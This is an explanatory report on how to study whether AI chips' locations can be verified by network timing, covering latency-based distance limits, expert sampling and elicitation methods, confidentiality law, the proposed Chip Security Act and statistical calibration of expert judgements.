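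IAPS tested a case with real network data. The average one-way time between Tokyo and a server in Osaka was 4.665 milliseconds. A chip with that delay must be within 933 km of Osaka, which makes a location in China implausible. Between Shanghai and Osaka, the time was 24.24 milliseconds, which raises the limit to 4,848 km and covers all of Japan and much of China. From that result, a regulator can conclude only that the chip's owner has failed to show that it is outside China.

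A fast reply therefore shows that a chip is near, but a slow one shows very little, because an owner can add delay but cannot make a signal travel faster than light. Ordinary networks also cause delays. IAPS found that a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about as long as one between Seoul and Bratislava, which is some nine times as far away. O'Gara and colleagues mention a statistical alternative that uses past measurements of which places usually produce a given delay to pick the most likely location. Estimating where a chip probably is differs from showing that it is near, so a researcher should not ask experts about both under the same name.

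Outsiders can test how tight the limits are in practice. In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) rented Nvidia GPUs as ordinary customers and timed the network path to them. For a Blackwell B200, the nearest of 169 public measuring points recorded a round trip of 0.79 milliseconds, which means the GPU was at most 79 km from that point. They excluded one point with a physically impossible reading, presumably because its location was registered wrongly. The remaining points together put the machine within 44 km of its claimed site. For a machine in Bulgaria, with fewer and more distant measuring points, the tightest single limit was 3,168 km, and the test could not rule out Reykjavik as the location.

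So an outsider with a modest budget can find out how many servers a region needs. But these timings came from the host machine's network connection, and the GPU signed nothing during them, so they don't include the time a GPU takes to sign.

### Why the fastest reply matters

If a round trip takes 12 milliseconds and the people running the check subtract 2 for the chip's reply, the distance limit is 1,000 km. If they subtract nothing, it is 1,200 km.

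The 2 milliseconds may be accurate for a typical chip but still be the wrong figure to use. If a smuggler can get the same signature out of his chip in half a millisecond, the signal has 11.5 milliseconds for travel. His chip can then be 1,150 km away while the system certifies that it is within 1,000. Each extra millisecond subtracted lets a chip be another 100 km beyond the certified limit. Subtracting too little only loosens the limit, so more honest owners fail to prove where their chips are. The safe figure is therefore the shortest time in which anyone could get a reply from the chip, even by overclocking it, cooling it or giving it nothing else to do.

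Published timings do not supply this figure. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports that 100 full attestations of a machine with an H200 GPU and an Intel processor took 1.161 seconds on average. With nothing subtracted, that much time would allow a distance of 116,000 km, almost three times around the Earth. The standard deviation of 31 milliseconds alone corresponds to about 3,100 km. Ranganathan and colleagues warn that if processing times vary a lot, the checker has to allow for the variation, and an attacker can use the allowance.

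However, the *EnclaveX* timing includes gathering evidence from both processors and having a verifier check it. A location check needs only a signature, which some hardware can produce much faster. In *ExclaveFL* (2024), an AMD processor's security unit delivered a signed report in under 7 milliseconds, and a virtual security module took 4 milliseconds. Neither device is a GPU, and these figures aren't minimum signing times.

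More testing would not establish the fastest possible reply time. A signed reply in 3 milliseconds shows that the minimum is 3 milliseconds or less, but the check is safe only if nobody can reply faster than some guaranteed limit. That guarantee has to come from knowledge of the design: which processor holds the key, how fast its clock can run before it fails, and whether it can do part of the work before the server's number arrives. Nvidia's firmware and security engineers are most likely to know all of this. A former engineer might know it for an older chip. Specialists in attacking hardware could say how far below the designer's figure a modified chip might get, and server makers know how much delay the rest of the machine adds, since an ordinary processor normally has to relay the GPU's messages.

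The protocols that Ranganathan and colleagues describe might avoid the problem, because the slow cryptography can take place before and after the timed part, which consists of single-bit questions and replies. Another question for the designer is whether a GPU's firmware could manage such an exchange. If it could, signing speed would matter much less.

The same unknown affects a method designed to work without keys. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, identify a chip by tiny manufacturing differences that show up when its many processing units race to update a shared counter. On 24 rented H200s, one run picked out the right chip 98.8% of the time, and the better of two runs did so every time. But each run took about 2.9 seconds, so a smuggler who could do the calculation 1% faster would gain 29 milliseconds, enough to hide 2,900 km of distance. Tee and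 Happel developed their test by trial and error, and they write that proprietary knowledge of the GPU's inner workings would greatly help establish whether the test is secure.

### Assuming the worst

If nobody will supply a private figure, researchers can use the least favourable value and check whether their conclusion still holds. Here that means subtracting no time for the reply. They can also assume that the smuggler has radio or laser links, whose signals travel at up to 300,000 km per second. Each millisecond of round-trip time then allows 150 km of distance, so the 12-millisecond round trip gives a limit of 1,800 km.

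This caution makes it harder for honest owners to prove where their chips are. IAPS applied the higher speed to real network timings and thought that nearby chips might fail to prove their location quite often, perhaps more than half the time. With a server in the same city, though, the worst case may be good enough, because a round trip of 2 milliseconds still gives a limit of 300 km, which is precise enough for most places that are not near a border. Doing this calculation before looking for interviewees makes sense because it shows which private facts would change the answer. For example, there is no need to ask Nvidia about a difference of 2 milliseconds if it would not affect the decision.

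Harack, Trager and colleagues apply the approach to a whole study in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They assume that developers can train large models across many small, scattered data centres with little loss, that algorithms may improve quickly, that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that treaties may have to cover even that work. A scheme that works under all four assumptions should also work in easier conditions, but combining several pessimistic assumptions can lead a study to reject a proposal that would have worked in practice. The approach also does not help with quantities such as a development schedule, which has no natural worst value comparable to the zero limit on the reply time.

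### Who knows what

For the questions that remain, a researcher has roughly seven groups to draw on.

| Group | What they know best | How fresh it is | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designer's current staff | Firmware, keys, reply times, schedules | Current | Low, since the employer has a stake and may vet the answers |
| Chip designer's former staff | The same, up to the day they left | Ages with each generation of chips | Varies: some hold shares, some bear grudges |
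| Rival designers' staff | How long similar work takes | Current for their own chips | Mixed, since a rule may hurt the competitor or bind everyone |
| Cloud operators | Network delays, faults, repair routines | Current | Mixed, since they depend on the designer and would run the checks |
| Academics | Protocols, known attacks, measurement methods | Current for published work | Usually higher, but funding and past positions matter |
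| Security testers | What attacks cost in practice | Current for chips they have attacked | Mixed, since many sell tests or defences |
| Officials | Smuggling cases, what enforcers can handle | Current, though partly secret | Depends on the agency's policy |

No group is best on every criterion, and the people who know most about the chip are the least independent. It is therefore better to choose respondents for each question than to put every question to one panel. The seven professors interviewed for a later brief, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, were well placed to advise on network timing, but not on how fast an Nvidia chip produces a digital signature. Their interviews led to the brief's rule of taking the fastest of about 20 pings, since congestion can only add delay.

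The same person can also be a strong source on one point and a weaker one on another. In AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025), James Petrie says that Nvidia would probably not need to do "that much work" to add location verification. He bases this on his time as a firmware engineer at Intel a few years earlier, which is relevant experience but from another company and getting old. By then Petrie was at the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy organisation, and he also writes proposals for governing AI through hardware. He was open about where his estimate came from, so readers can discount it accordingly. For the location of the secret key, he relied on Nvidia's public documents, which are a better source than memory.

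### Finding people and knowing when to stop

Researchers recruit experts by purposive sampling, which means choosing people for what they can contribute. They can't sample at random because there is no list of, for example, the engineers who understand how a GPU signs messages. They use their list of questions to decide whom to recruit, ideally finding at least two people from different employers for each question that could change the conclusion. They can find candidates among the inventors named in patents, the speakers listed in conference programmes, and the programmers who wrote open-source drivers.

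People with no public profile are harder to find, so researchers use snowball sampling, in which each interviewee suggests others. This works well for reaching people such as the technicians who replace faulty GPUs in a data centre. But people tend to recommend colleagues and friends, who learned the same things in the same places. It helps to start from several people who don't know each other, limit how many names to accept from any one of them, and end each interview by asking, "Who would tell me that you're wrong?" Researchers should also record who recommended whom, so that they can later check whether five interviewees who agree were all reached through the same person.

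When to stop gathering evidence depends on the kind of question. One authentic design document may be enough to establish a fact. For a list of possible attacks or objections, the usual rule is to stop at saturation, when new interviews add nothing new. A team might decide in advance to stop interviewing a group after three interviews in a row add no attack to the list. Saturation can mislead in a snowball sample, though, because the researcher may have exhausted one circle of acquaintances rather than the subject. For numerical estimates, hearing the same figure repeatedly is weak evidence unless the interviewees arrived at it independently.

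### Interests and refusals

Every expert should fill in the same short form, which asks about employers, clients, shares, patents, research funding and public positions on the proposed rule. Excluding everyone with an interest would exclude nearly everyone who knows the reply time, so it is more practical to limit what each person judges. Best's remarks in Semiconductor Engineering show where that limit might be. He explains that the owner of a private data centre can impersonate the outside servers against which a chip measures its distance, and any network engineer can check that. He then recommends a security processor that runs full networking software "like ours do". He may be right, but somebody outside Rambus should judge whether chips need one.

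Think tanks and campaigners have interests too. An organisation that has promoted location verification for years would be embarrassed to discover that it doesn't work.

A study should report how many people declined to be interviewed. Suppose a team writes to ten Nvidia engineers and ten academics, and eight of the academics agree but none of the engineers do. Reporting only that "we interviewed eight experts" would be true but would hide the study's main weakness, which is that nobody from Nvidia took part. Interviewing more academics would not fill that gap, so the team has to report the questions that depend on Nvidia's private knowledge as unanswered, or assume the worst case. The team can infer little about the chip from the refusals, since an engineer bound by a confidentiality agreement would decline whether the feature was trivial or impossible. The refusals may still skew the sample,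 because the people most willing to talk about a disputed proposal are often those with strong views on it or those whose employers like what they are going to say.

### Why thirty-two experts may count as three

The literature on locating AI chips comes from a small group of people. Brass and Aarne wrote the 2024 study for IAPS and thanked Grunewald, Tim Fist, Gabriel Kulp, David Manheim and Konstantin Pilz, among others. Fist later co-wrote the CNAS paper on securing the chip supply chain, and Kulp co-wrote the review of hardware-enabled mechanisms with O'Gara. Aarne and Manheim are both listed as co-authors with Harack, and Aarne also wrote the paper on hardware guarantees with Petrie. Avellar and Grunewald thanked Aarne and Pilz in their 2026 publication. Tao Burga, who also co-wrote the CNAS paper, is a main source for both the AI Frontiers and the Semiconductor Engineering articles.

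The few people who work on the subject read each other's drafts. This probably removes mistakes, but it can also spread a mistaken assumption through half a dozen publications, and a researcher who interviews their authors may hear it from each one.

A standard formula from statistics shows how much this matters. Suppose that n experts estimate the same quantity, that their errors are of similar size, and that the errors of any two of them have correlation r. If σ² is the variance of one expert's error, the variance of the average is (σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r). For m fully independent experts it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent experts that the panel is worth:

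m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

| Correlation between errors | 13 experts count as | 32 experts count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 32 |
| 0.1 | 5.9 | 7.8 |
| 0.3 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

If 32 people, as many as RAND interviewed, made estimates whose errors had a correlation of 0.3, their average would be about as reliable as that of three independent experts. A panel of 13 would do almost as well. Even a thousand people would be equivalent to only 3.3 independent experts, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation.

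The 0.3 is illustrative, since nobody has measured the figure for these panels. To estimate it, researchers would need to ask experts questions with known answers and check whether their errors are correlated. The formula also applies only to averages of numerical estimates. A thirtieth interviewee may still be the first to mention a new attack, and an engineer who has looked up the reply time in a design document is a better source for it than any number of people guessing.

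When the answer has to be an estimate, adding experts from different circles helps more than adding experts from the same one. Twelve people from one circle, whose errors have a correlation of 0.3, are equivalent to 2.8 independent experts. Four people from each of three circles, such as former chip designers, cloud network engineers and hardware attackers, are equivalent to 6.3 if errors in one circle are unrelated to errors in another. That is the best case, since the three circles will have read some of the same material, but adding twenty more people from the original circle would have raised the figure only from 2.8 to 3.1.

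## Getting confidential information lawfully

Nvidia's engineers probably know, or could look up, the shortest time in which an H100 can sign a message, but most of them are not free to tell a researcher. A study team needs to know what insiders may lawfully share, because an insider who shares more than that can lose a job or face prosecution, and the company can sue the researcher as well. This section describes American rules, since Nvidia and most of the leading AI developers are based in the United States. A team should still have a lawyer read its plan before the first interview, especially if it works in more than one country.

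### What binds an insider

Nearly everyone who works for a chip designer has signed a confidentiality agreement, and the duty usually outlasts the job. Many employers also want to approve any outside interview. Confidentiality agreements do not normally cover an engineer's general skill, which she is free to take to her next employer. A former Nvidia engineer can therefore usually say how long five people need to write and test a piece of signed firmware, but not how long her old team spent on a feature that Nvidia never announced. The boundary is often unclear, and the interviewer should let her decide where it is. It helps to tell her at the start to hold back anything she must keep confidential for an employer, or for that employer's customers and suppliers.

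Researchers can themselves be liable under trade-secret law, which protects information that is valuable because competitors do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, it is improper to get such information by persuading someone to break a duty of secrecy, or by posing as a customer. A researcher who publishes a figure can be liable if she had reason to know that it came from such a breach, even if she never asked for it. The Act does not treat reverse engineering as improper, so outsiders may probe a chip they have bought, as Gu and colleagues did, unless a contract or software licence forbids it. The Act also protects insiders who report a suspected crime in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but not those who confide in a think tank.

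Export rules restrict certain technical information as well as goods, and telling a foreign national something controlled can count as exporting it to that person's country, even if both people are in California. Before a technical interview, the team therefore needs to know who will be on the call, who will read the notes and where it will store them. Published information is generally exempt, and the problem mostly goes away if the team asks only about published designs and general engineering experience.

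A chip designer's plans can also move its share price. In 2011 a New York jury convicted Winifred Jiau, a consultant who had sold hedge funds confidential earnings figures for the chip companies Nvidia and Marvell. She worked through an expert network, a business that charges clients for conversations with industry insiders. Insider trading law also matters to researchers who ask how long a hardware change takes, because a hedge fund would pay to hear about a delay to an unreleased chip. They can instead ask about a chip generation already on sale. Team members should not trade in the companies they study, and the team should find out whether its funders do.

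Security clearances bring a lifelong duty not to disclose classified information, with criminal penalties for breaking it. The duty continues after a leak, so a former official may be unable to confirm something that newspapers have already printed. In its interviews about model weights, RAND addressed this by asking for "(publicly available)" examples of attacks. This protects the official, but the answers can still reflect classified information. If a former intelligence officer says only that she would take a certain attack seriously, the interviewer can't tell whether she is reasoning from general experience or recalling something classified.

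### The interview, from consent to fact-checking

An appendix to RAND's report lists the questions from its first round of interviews. RAND calls the protocol informal because the wording varied and interviewers chose questions to suit each expert. The list is a good guide to the open part of an interview but needs additions before and after.

Before an interview, the team should get the expert's consent and tell her who is paying for the study, who will see the notes, whether anyone is recording, and the last date she can withdraw. They should also agree on how the team may attribute what she says. Phrases such as "on background" mean different things to different people, so a plain sentence is safer, such as "We may use what you tell us, but we won't name you or your employer." RAND's printed questions include no wording on attribution. Researchers should not promise absolute secrecy, because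 a court can order them to hand over notes. Keeping names in a separate file and deleting recordings after writing them up limits the harm if that happens.

A few days before the interview, the team sends the expert a short description of the design it wants to discuss. For ping-based location verification, one page is enough to describe what the server sends, what the chip signs, and what the team assumes the smuggler can do. Everything on the page should come from published sources, and it should include no estimates of cost or time, for reasons explained below. Sending it early gives the expert time to think and lets her show it to her employer's lawyer if she needs permission. RAND's interviewers began with a short description of the report's goals.

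RAND started with open questions. It asked what the expert thought of the report's goals and scope, then which attacks AI companies should be addressing, and which of those were "important and underappreciated". It then asked about protective measures, including which ones the expert would most advocate after considering drawbacks such as lost productivity. The interviewers brought up controversial suggestions from other people only after these questions. The order matters because an expert who spends the first twenty minutes on other people's ideas may never get to her own.

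Open questions often produce answers such as "it would take a while". The interviewer can then ask about limits, such as whether the firmware update could take under a month or over two years. If the engineer rules out both, the interviewer narrows the range from each end until the engineer hesitates. An engineer who hesitates at three months and again at a year has given a range of three to twelve months, although she might have refused to name a figure if asked outright.

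An expert's reasons for the limits are often more useful than the limits themselves. An engineer who says a month is impossible might explain that every release goes through six weeks of tests on all the supported circuit boards. A second engineer can confirm or dispute that, and the two may find that they had different updates in mind. The interviewer then asks what would change the first engineer's mind. She might say that a month would be realistic if the existing attestation code could already sign a number sent by a server, and the team can look for that feature in the documentation. An expert who can't think of anything that would change her answer may be defending a position.

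RAND's list has no questions about limits or about what would change the expert's mind, though its interviewers followed up on answers in discussion and collected feasibility scores separately. The list ends with useful requests for other people to talk to, other things to read, and the expert's review of a draft.

Two interviewers work better than one, because one can listen while the other writes. Their notes should keep the expert's words separate from their own inferences, since "she sounded doubtful" can easily become "she doubted it" a month later. They send the expert the notes and ask whether they are accurate and whether they contain anything she was not free to share. The team corrects any factual errors she finds, but if she changes a judgement, it keeps both versions with their dates, because a second answer given after a talk with her employer may be less candid. RAND also gave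 its experts parts of its analysis to correct, including the list of attacks and the definitions of the attackers.

### Judgement without secrets

A reaction to someone else's design can be very informative without revealing anything confidential. Suppose the team proposes that a GPU's security processor sign a random number from a nearby server. An engineer might point out that the team has forgotten the ordinary processor that relays the message, or that cloud operators won't install new firmware while a customer's job is running. She draws on experience the team lacks, but she comments only on the team's design and doesn't need to describe Nvidia's.

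An expert can still reveal a confidential figure without stating it if she answers enough questions about its limits. If the H100's signing time could be anything from 0 to 32 milliseconds, five yes-or-no questions that each halve the range would determine it to within one millisecond. Questions about limits therefore suit quantities that the expert has to estimate, such as the length of a project. If she knows a confidential figure, the team should ask only about the one threshold that would change its conclusion, and only if she has permission to answer.

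Badly worded questions also bias the answers. "What are the main obstacles?" assumes that there are obstacles, and "How would you build it?" assumes that someone could. An expert who wants to be helpful will answer either one. It is fairer to ask everyone for the best reason the design would work and the best reason it would fail. People also tend to criticize a design less when its author is in the room, so the team can present two rival designs without saying which it prefers.

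Mentioning numbers is especially risky because of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever figure one has just heard. In a 1974 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune, rigged to stop at 10 or 65, in front of their subjects, then asked what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median answer was 25 for those who saw 10 and 45 for those who saw 65, even though the wheel had nothing to do with the question. An estimate from a researcher who has studied the subject for a year, such as "We think it would take about six months", sounds like evidence, so it could easily have a stronger effect. The team should get the expert's own estimate before sharing anyone else's. Even "could it be under a month?" is an anchor, so the interviewer should start by asking about both extremes.

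### Four ways to see more

Even a good interview will not reveal some facts. A company willing to help can give researchers more information under one of four main arrangements.

| Route | What the researchers gain | Cost in independence | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-disclosure agreement | Documents and engineers that the company chooses | The company can end the access or sue over a disputed sentence | Conclusions, often without the evidence |
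| Company review before publication | Corrections and sometimes better data | The company sees criticism early and can press for changes | Everything except genuine secrets, if the researchers keep the final say |
| Trusted third party | An answer to a question agreed in advance | They depend on the third party's skill and honesty | The answer, often a yes, a no or a total |
| Outside audit | An auditor's opinion | The company usually pays the auditor and helps to set the scope | A certificate or summary, rarely the full findings |

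A non-disclosure agreement gives a researcher the closest look at confidential material, but it also causes the most trouble later. Once she has read Nvidia's internal firmware documents, for example, she will find it hard to prove that a later inference came from public patents. She should therefore finish the work that relies on public sources first and leave a dated copy with someone outside the team. The agreement should cover only material that the company has marked as confidential, exclude anything already public, and let her say in print that she signed it. Readers will have little reason to trust her conclusions if the agreement lets the company veto them.

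Review before publication is much lighter, because the researchers don't need to receive any secrets. The usual safeguards are a deadline, perhaps 30 days, and a rule that the company may comment only on factual errors and confidential information. The weak point is that a company can call a finding confidential when it is merely embarrassing, so the researchers should ask for a reason each time the company claims confidentiality and record every change they make.

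A trusted third party can examine confidential information and disclose only the answer to a specific question. The US Census Bureau does something similar when it lets economists study companies' confidential returns in secure rooms and take out only results that officials have checked. For the H100, Nvidia could show its design documents to an independent hardware laboratory, which would publicly report only whether signing is guaranteed to take at least one millisecond, even on a chip that its owner has modified. If it is, the people running a location check could subtract that millisecond, which would tighten the distance limit by 100 km. The laboratory would need expertise in attacking hardware, because design documents describe only how the chip should behave.

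Audits work best where a detailed standard already exists. The United States and Canada run such a scheme for cryptographic modules, the parts of a product that hold keys and encrypt data. The maker pays an accredited laboratory to test the module against a published standard called FIPS 140, government staff review the results, and the public can read a certificate and a description of the module's security rules. A buyer learns that the module meets the standard, but a feasibility study may need information the standard doesn't cover, such as whether existing firmware could reply to a ping.

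### What officials can demand

All four routes depend on the company's consent. The US government has some powers that do not.

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to provide information for studies of the industrial base, meaning the country's capacity to supply what its defence needs. The Commerce Department collects this information through surveys. A company that wilfully refuses to answer can be fined up to $10,000, and the person responsible can be imprisoned for up to a year. If a company asks for confidentiality, officials may not publish its answers unless the president finds that keeping them secret would harm national defence. Section 705 expires unless Congress renews it, so anyone planning to use it for a study should check that it is in force.

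The power could in principle cover both chip tracking and weight theft. President Biden's 2023 order on AI used the Defense Production Act to require developers of the most powerful models to report how they protected their weights, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A similar survey could ask chip designers how fast their products can sign a message. But outside researchers might still learn nothing. The government normally protects companies by publishing only totals and averages, and if one company dominates the market, even those could reveal its approximate figures, so the government might not publish them.

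The government also can't compel companies to disclose information they don't have. When the Commerce Department surveyed companies about older-generation chips in 2024, many could not tell whether their products contained chips from Chinese factories.

Sometimes the threat of compulsion is enough to get companies to share information. In September 2021, during a worldwide chip shortage, Commerce asked chip makers and their customers about stocks, delivery times, backlogs and leading customers. Answering was voluntary, but Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, signalled that she had other tools if companies did not cooperate. Commerce received more than 150 responses, and reported in January 2022 that the median customer's stock of key chips had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five. Respondents could file a confidential version alongside a public one, and TSMC said that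 it had not handed over data on specific customers. The request worked well for totals, which the government needed, but a feasibility study more often needs a detail about one product, which is the kind of information TSMC withheld.

Letters from members of Congress have no legal force by themselves, but a committee can follow them up with a subpoena, and lying to a congressional investigation can be a crime. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave sworn testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. He had already spent more than 11 hours that week answering questions from House lawmakers behind closed doors (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*), which is more time than most researchers will ever get with him.

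Hearings are a poor way to settle engineering questions, however. Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, lists the main subjects as smuggling, Nvidia's sales to the Singapore-based company Megaspeed, and Huang's relationship with one of Megaspeed's former executives. Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, wrote that Nvidia had deployed technology called Fleet Intelligence "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling". An engineer could not test this claim, because it gives no figures and does not describe an attacker. Company staff can be franker in private. Representative Bill Foster says in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) that Nvidia staff told him chip tracking was feasible but never put it in writing.

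### The study that the Chip Security Act would require

Congress can also order a department to carry out a feasibility study. The Chip Security Act, a bill meant to stop the smuggling of AI chips, would require one, but it was not yet law in early December 2026. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported on 4 December that congressional leaders had agreed to include the act in the annual defence bill, whose text they expected to release within days.

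*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), the version offered in June, gives a good idea of the study, although the final text may differ. Commerce would have 210 days from enactment to identify ways of checking whether a chip had been diverted, analyse their cost and recommend a set that is technically feasible and cost-effective. It would have to consult companies in the supply chain, experts in fields such as firmware and hardware security, and academic researchers. The report to Congress would be unclassified, with a classified annex if necessary. Proposed regulations would follow by day 270 and a final rule within a year.

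The June text requires chip security mechanisms only "to the extent consistent with the recommendations" in the study. A House committee passed an earlier version in March that required them "to the maximum extent practicable" (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). Under the June wording, a chip designer could avoid having to build a mechanism by convincing those conducting the study that it was infeasible. The companies that Commerce must consult would have a strong interest in what the study concludes, and the text does not say how officials should weigh their answers.

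The bill also doesn't clearly let Commerce compel those answers. The June text allows the department to require information from anyone involved in designing an AI chip for export, including "essential information relating to the chip security mechanisms". But this power is meant for maintaining a record of where exported chips are and who uses them, and it appears in the part of the bill on the later rules, not the part that orders the first study. For that study, Commerce would probably have to rely on voluntary answers or on another law, such as section 705.

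Under another clause, nothing in the June text may be read as requiring Commerce to mandate location verification that depends on physical changes to hardware. The study therefore mainly needs to find out what software and firmware can do on unmodified chips.

Further assessments would follow within two years and then annually for three years. The bill as introduced in the U.S. Senate had allowed one year for a comparable assessment. The later studies would cover how anti-tampering methods affect a chip's performance and any new weaknesses they might introduce. They would also have to estimate the cost of defeating the methods on a large scale, which is a natural subject for expert elicitation.

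### The auditors due by 31 December 2026

On 3 December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed with the White House to let in external auditors by the end of the year, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (The Jerusalem Post). This sets a deadline for promises made in September, which Duball describes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* as a plan for independent audits and "robust internal controls". The agreement is voluntary, and a company that misses the deadline faces no penalty.

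The auditors' published remit is about AI models, so Nvidia's presence on the list does not mean that an auditor will soon examine its chips. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each company must set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an external auditor to do the same. The headline of *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) uses similar words. Nvidia develops models as well as chips, so its auditor will have models to examine.

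The companies also have January deadlines for standards on internal controls. If those standards cover the theft of model weights, an auditor might ask how well the hardware protects the weights. Tracking exported chips is further from what the audits are meant to cover. Nvidia's auditor could do everything the White House has announced without learning which processor signs the H100's attestation reports.

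## Turning expert judgements into numbers

After interviewing experts, a study team must decide which of their phrases, such as "fairly hard" and "probably within a year", to turn into numbers, and how to combine the numbers when experts disagree.

### When a number is worth asking for

People can use the same word for very different probabilities. Morgan describes an exercise in which members of the executive committee of EPA's Science Advisory Board assigned probabilities to words proposed for the agency's cancer guidelines. The lowest probability that a member would call "likely" differed by a factor of about 10,000 across the committee, and the probabilities given for "likely" and "not likely" overlapped. So if two engineers both say that a smuggler is "unlikely" to extract a chip's key, one may mean a chance of one in five and the other one in ten thousand, and a regulator would want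 different rules in each case.

People tend to be overconfident when they give numerical estimates. Morgan summarises 21 studies, with more than 10,000 questions in total, in which people gave ranges that should have missed the true value only 2% of the time but missed it much more often. Physicists have made the same mistake. For over two decades, the stated uncertainty around the recommended value for the speed of light excluded the value accepted today.

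*The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* answers the complaint that such figures are over-precise by saying that experts who think so should adjust them. This is reasonable but only helps experts who notice that they are overconfident. Asking about limits helps reluctant interviewees name a figure, and can also widen ranges that are too narrow. In Morgan's example, a colleague says that the drive to the airport takes 45 minutes at most. When asked whether it has ever taken longer, he remembers a 60-minute drive that made him miss a flight, and raises his maximum to 65. The interviewer then asks for the probability of various times, and asks for the best estimate last.

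Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, say that the ideal subject for an elicitation is something people could measure in theory but not in practice, such as how toxic a new substance is to humans. The cost of extracting a key from an H100 nearly fits this description, because a team could measure it by hiring attackers, but few studies have the budget.

### Four procedures

Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method, which Dalkey and Helmer describe in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*. According to FactorDaily's *Making a risky decision without data to guide you*, their panel had four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. The panellists had to estimate how many 20-kiloton atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American munitions output to a quarter of its level.

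In a Delphi study, a coordinator sends experts a questionnaire and returns a statistical summary of their answers without saying who gave which. The experts then answer again. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version with four questionnaires, in which anyone outside the middle half of the answers has to defend or reconsider their figure. *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) reports that opinions usually converged sharply over the rounds.

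When experts' estimates converge, the experts may have learned from each other, or they may only be tired of defending themselves. Those near the median don't have to explain their estimates, so it is easier to move towards it. In a panel on chips, the outlier may be the one person who has worked on the firmware. Sackman (1974) called conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated in *Delphi Assessment*, another RAND publication. RAND's 1-to-5 scores for attacks on model weights came from a similar but looser process.

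The statisticians Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed the Sheffield framework, SHELF, which relies on a meeting of experts. The experts first review the evidence and privately write down their limits, medians and quartiles. A facilitator shows everyone the results, and the group discusses why they differ. The group then tries to agree on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion, and the facilitator fits a probability distribution to that view. *SHELF* (Gosling, 2018) describes the aim as a consensus reached by sharing information. Sharing information would be awkward for a panel of engineers from rival chip designers, who may not be free to explain their estimates to each other.

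*A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, sets out the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). Each expert makes a private estimate, discusses the results with the group, and then makes a second private estimate. The experts do not have to agree, and the analyst combines their second estimates. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), which used the protocol, explains that the discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and encourage critical thinking.

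Under the IDEA protocol, experts give the lowest plausible value for each quantity, the highest, their best guess, and how confident they are that the true value lies between the two limits. An engineer might say that a firmware update would take 3 to 14 months, most likely 6, and that she is 70% confident in the range. To compare her range with those of experts who gave other confidence levels, the analyst can multiply the distance from her best guess to each limit by 90/70, which gives a 90% range of about 2 to 16 months. This adjustment is crude, but it means she doesn't have to think in percentiles.

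*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) tested the protocol remotely on questions about natural resources. The pooled answers were almost always better than individual experts' answers, and the discussion improved the judgements further.

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who taught at Delft University of Technology, developed the classical model, a procedure for weighting experts' judgements by how well each expert does on a test.

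| Procedure | Contact between experts | Source of the group's answer | Main difficulty in a study of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Anonymous written rounds | Summary of the last round | A well-informed outlier may give way |
| SHELF | Meeting with a facilitator | A distribution the group agrees on | Rivals may be unable to speak openly |
| IDEA | Discussion between two private estimates | Usually an unweighted average | Poor judges count as much as good ones |
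| Classical model | None needed | Average weighted by test scores | Good test questions are scarce |

Research gives little help in choosing between them. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* reviewed the options and ran its own experiments, but found that the recommendations for almost every choice lacked empirical evidence. A team may reasonably choose based on who can talk to whom and how much time the experts can give.

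### Cooke's calibration score

In the classical model, researchers ask experts the questions a study needs answered along with seed questions, whose answers the researchers know or will soon know but the experts do not. For each question, an expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile, the figures she thinks the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

These figures divide the possible values into four intervals. If her probabilities are right, the true answers should fall into them in the long run in the proportions

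p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05).

The analyst counts how many of the n true answers fell into each interval and divides by n to get the observed shares, s. The distance between s and p is

I(s, p) = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ),

where ln is the natural logarithm and an empty interval contributes zero. I is zero if the shares match exactly and grows as they diverge. If the expert's probabilities are right and the questions are independent, 2nI approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, a standard curve for judging whether a mismatch is larger than chance would produce. It has three degrees of freedom here, because once three of the four shares are known the last one is fixed. The calibration score is the probability of a value at least as large as the one observed:

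C = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2nI).

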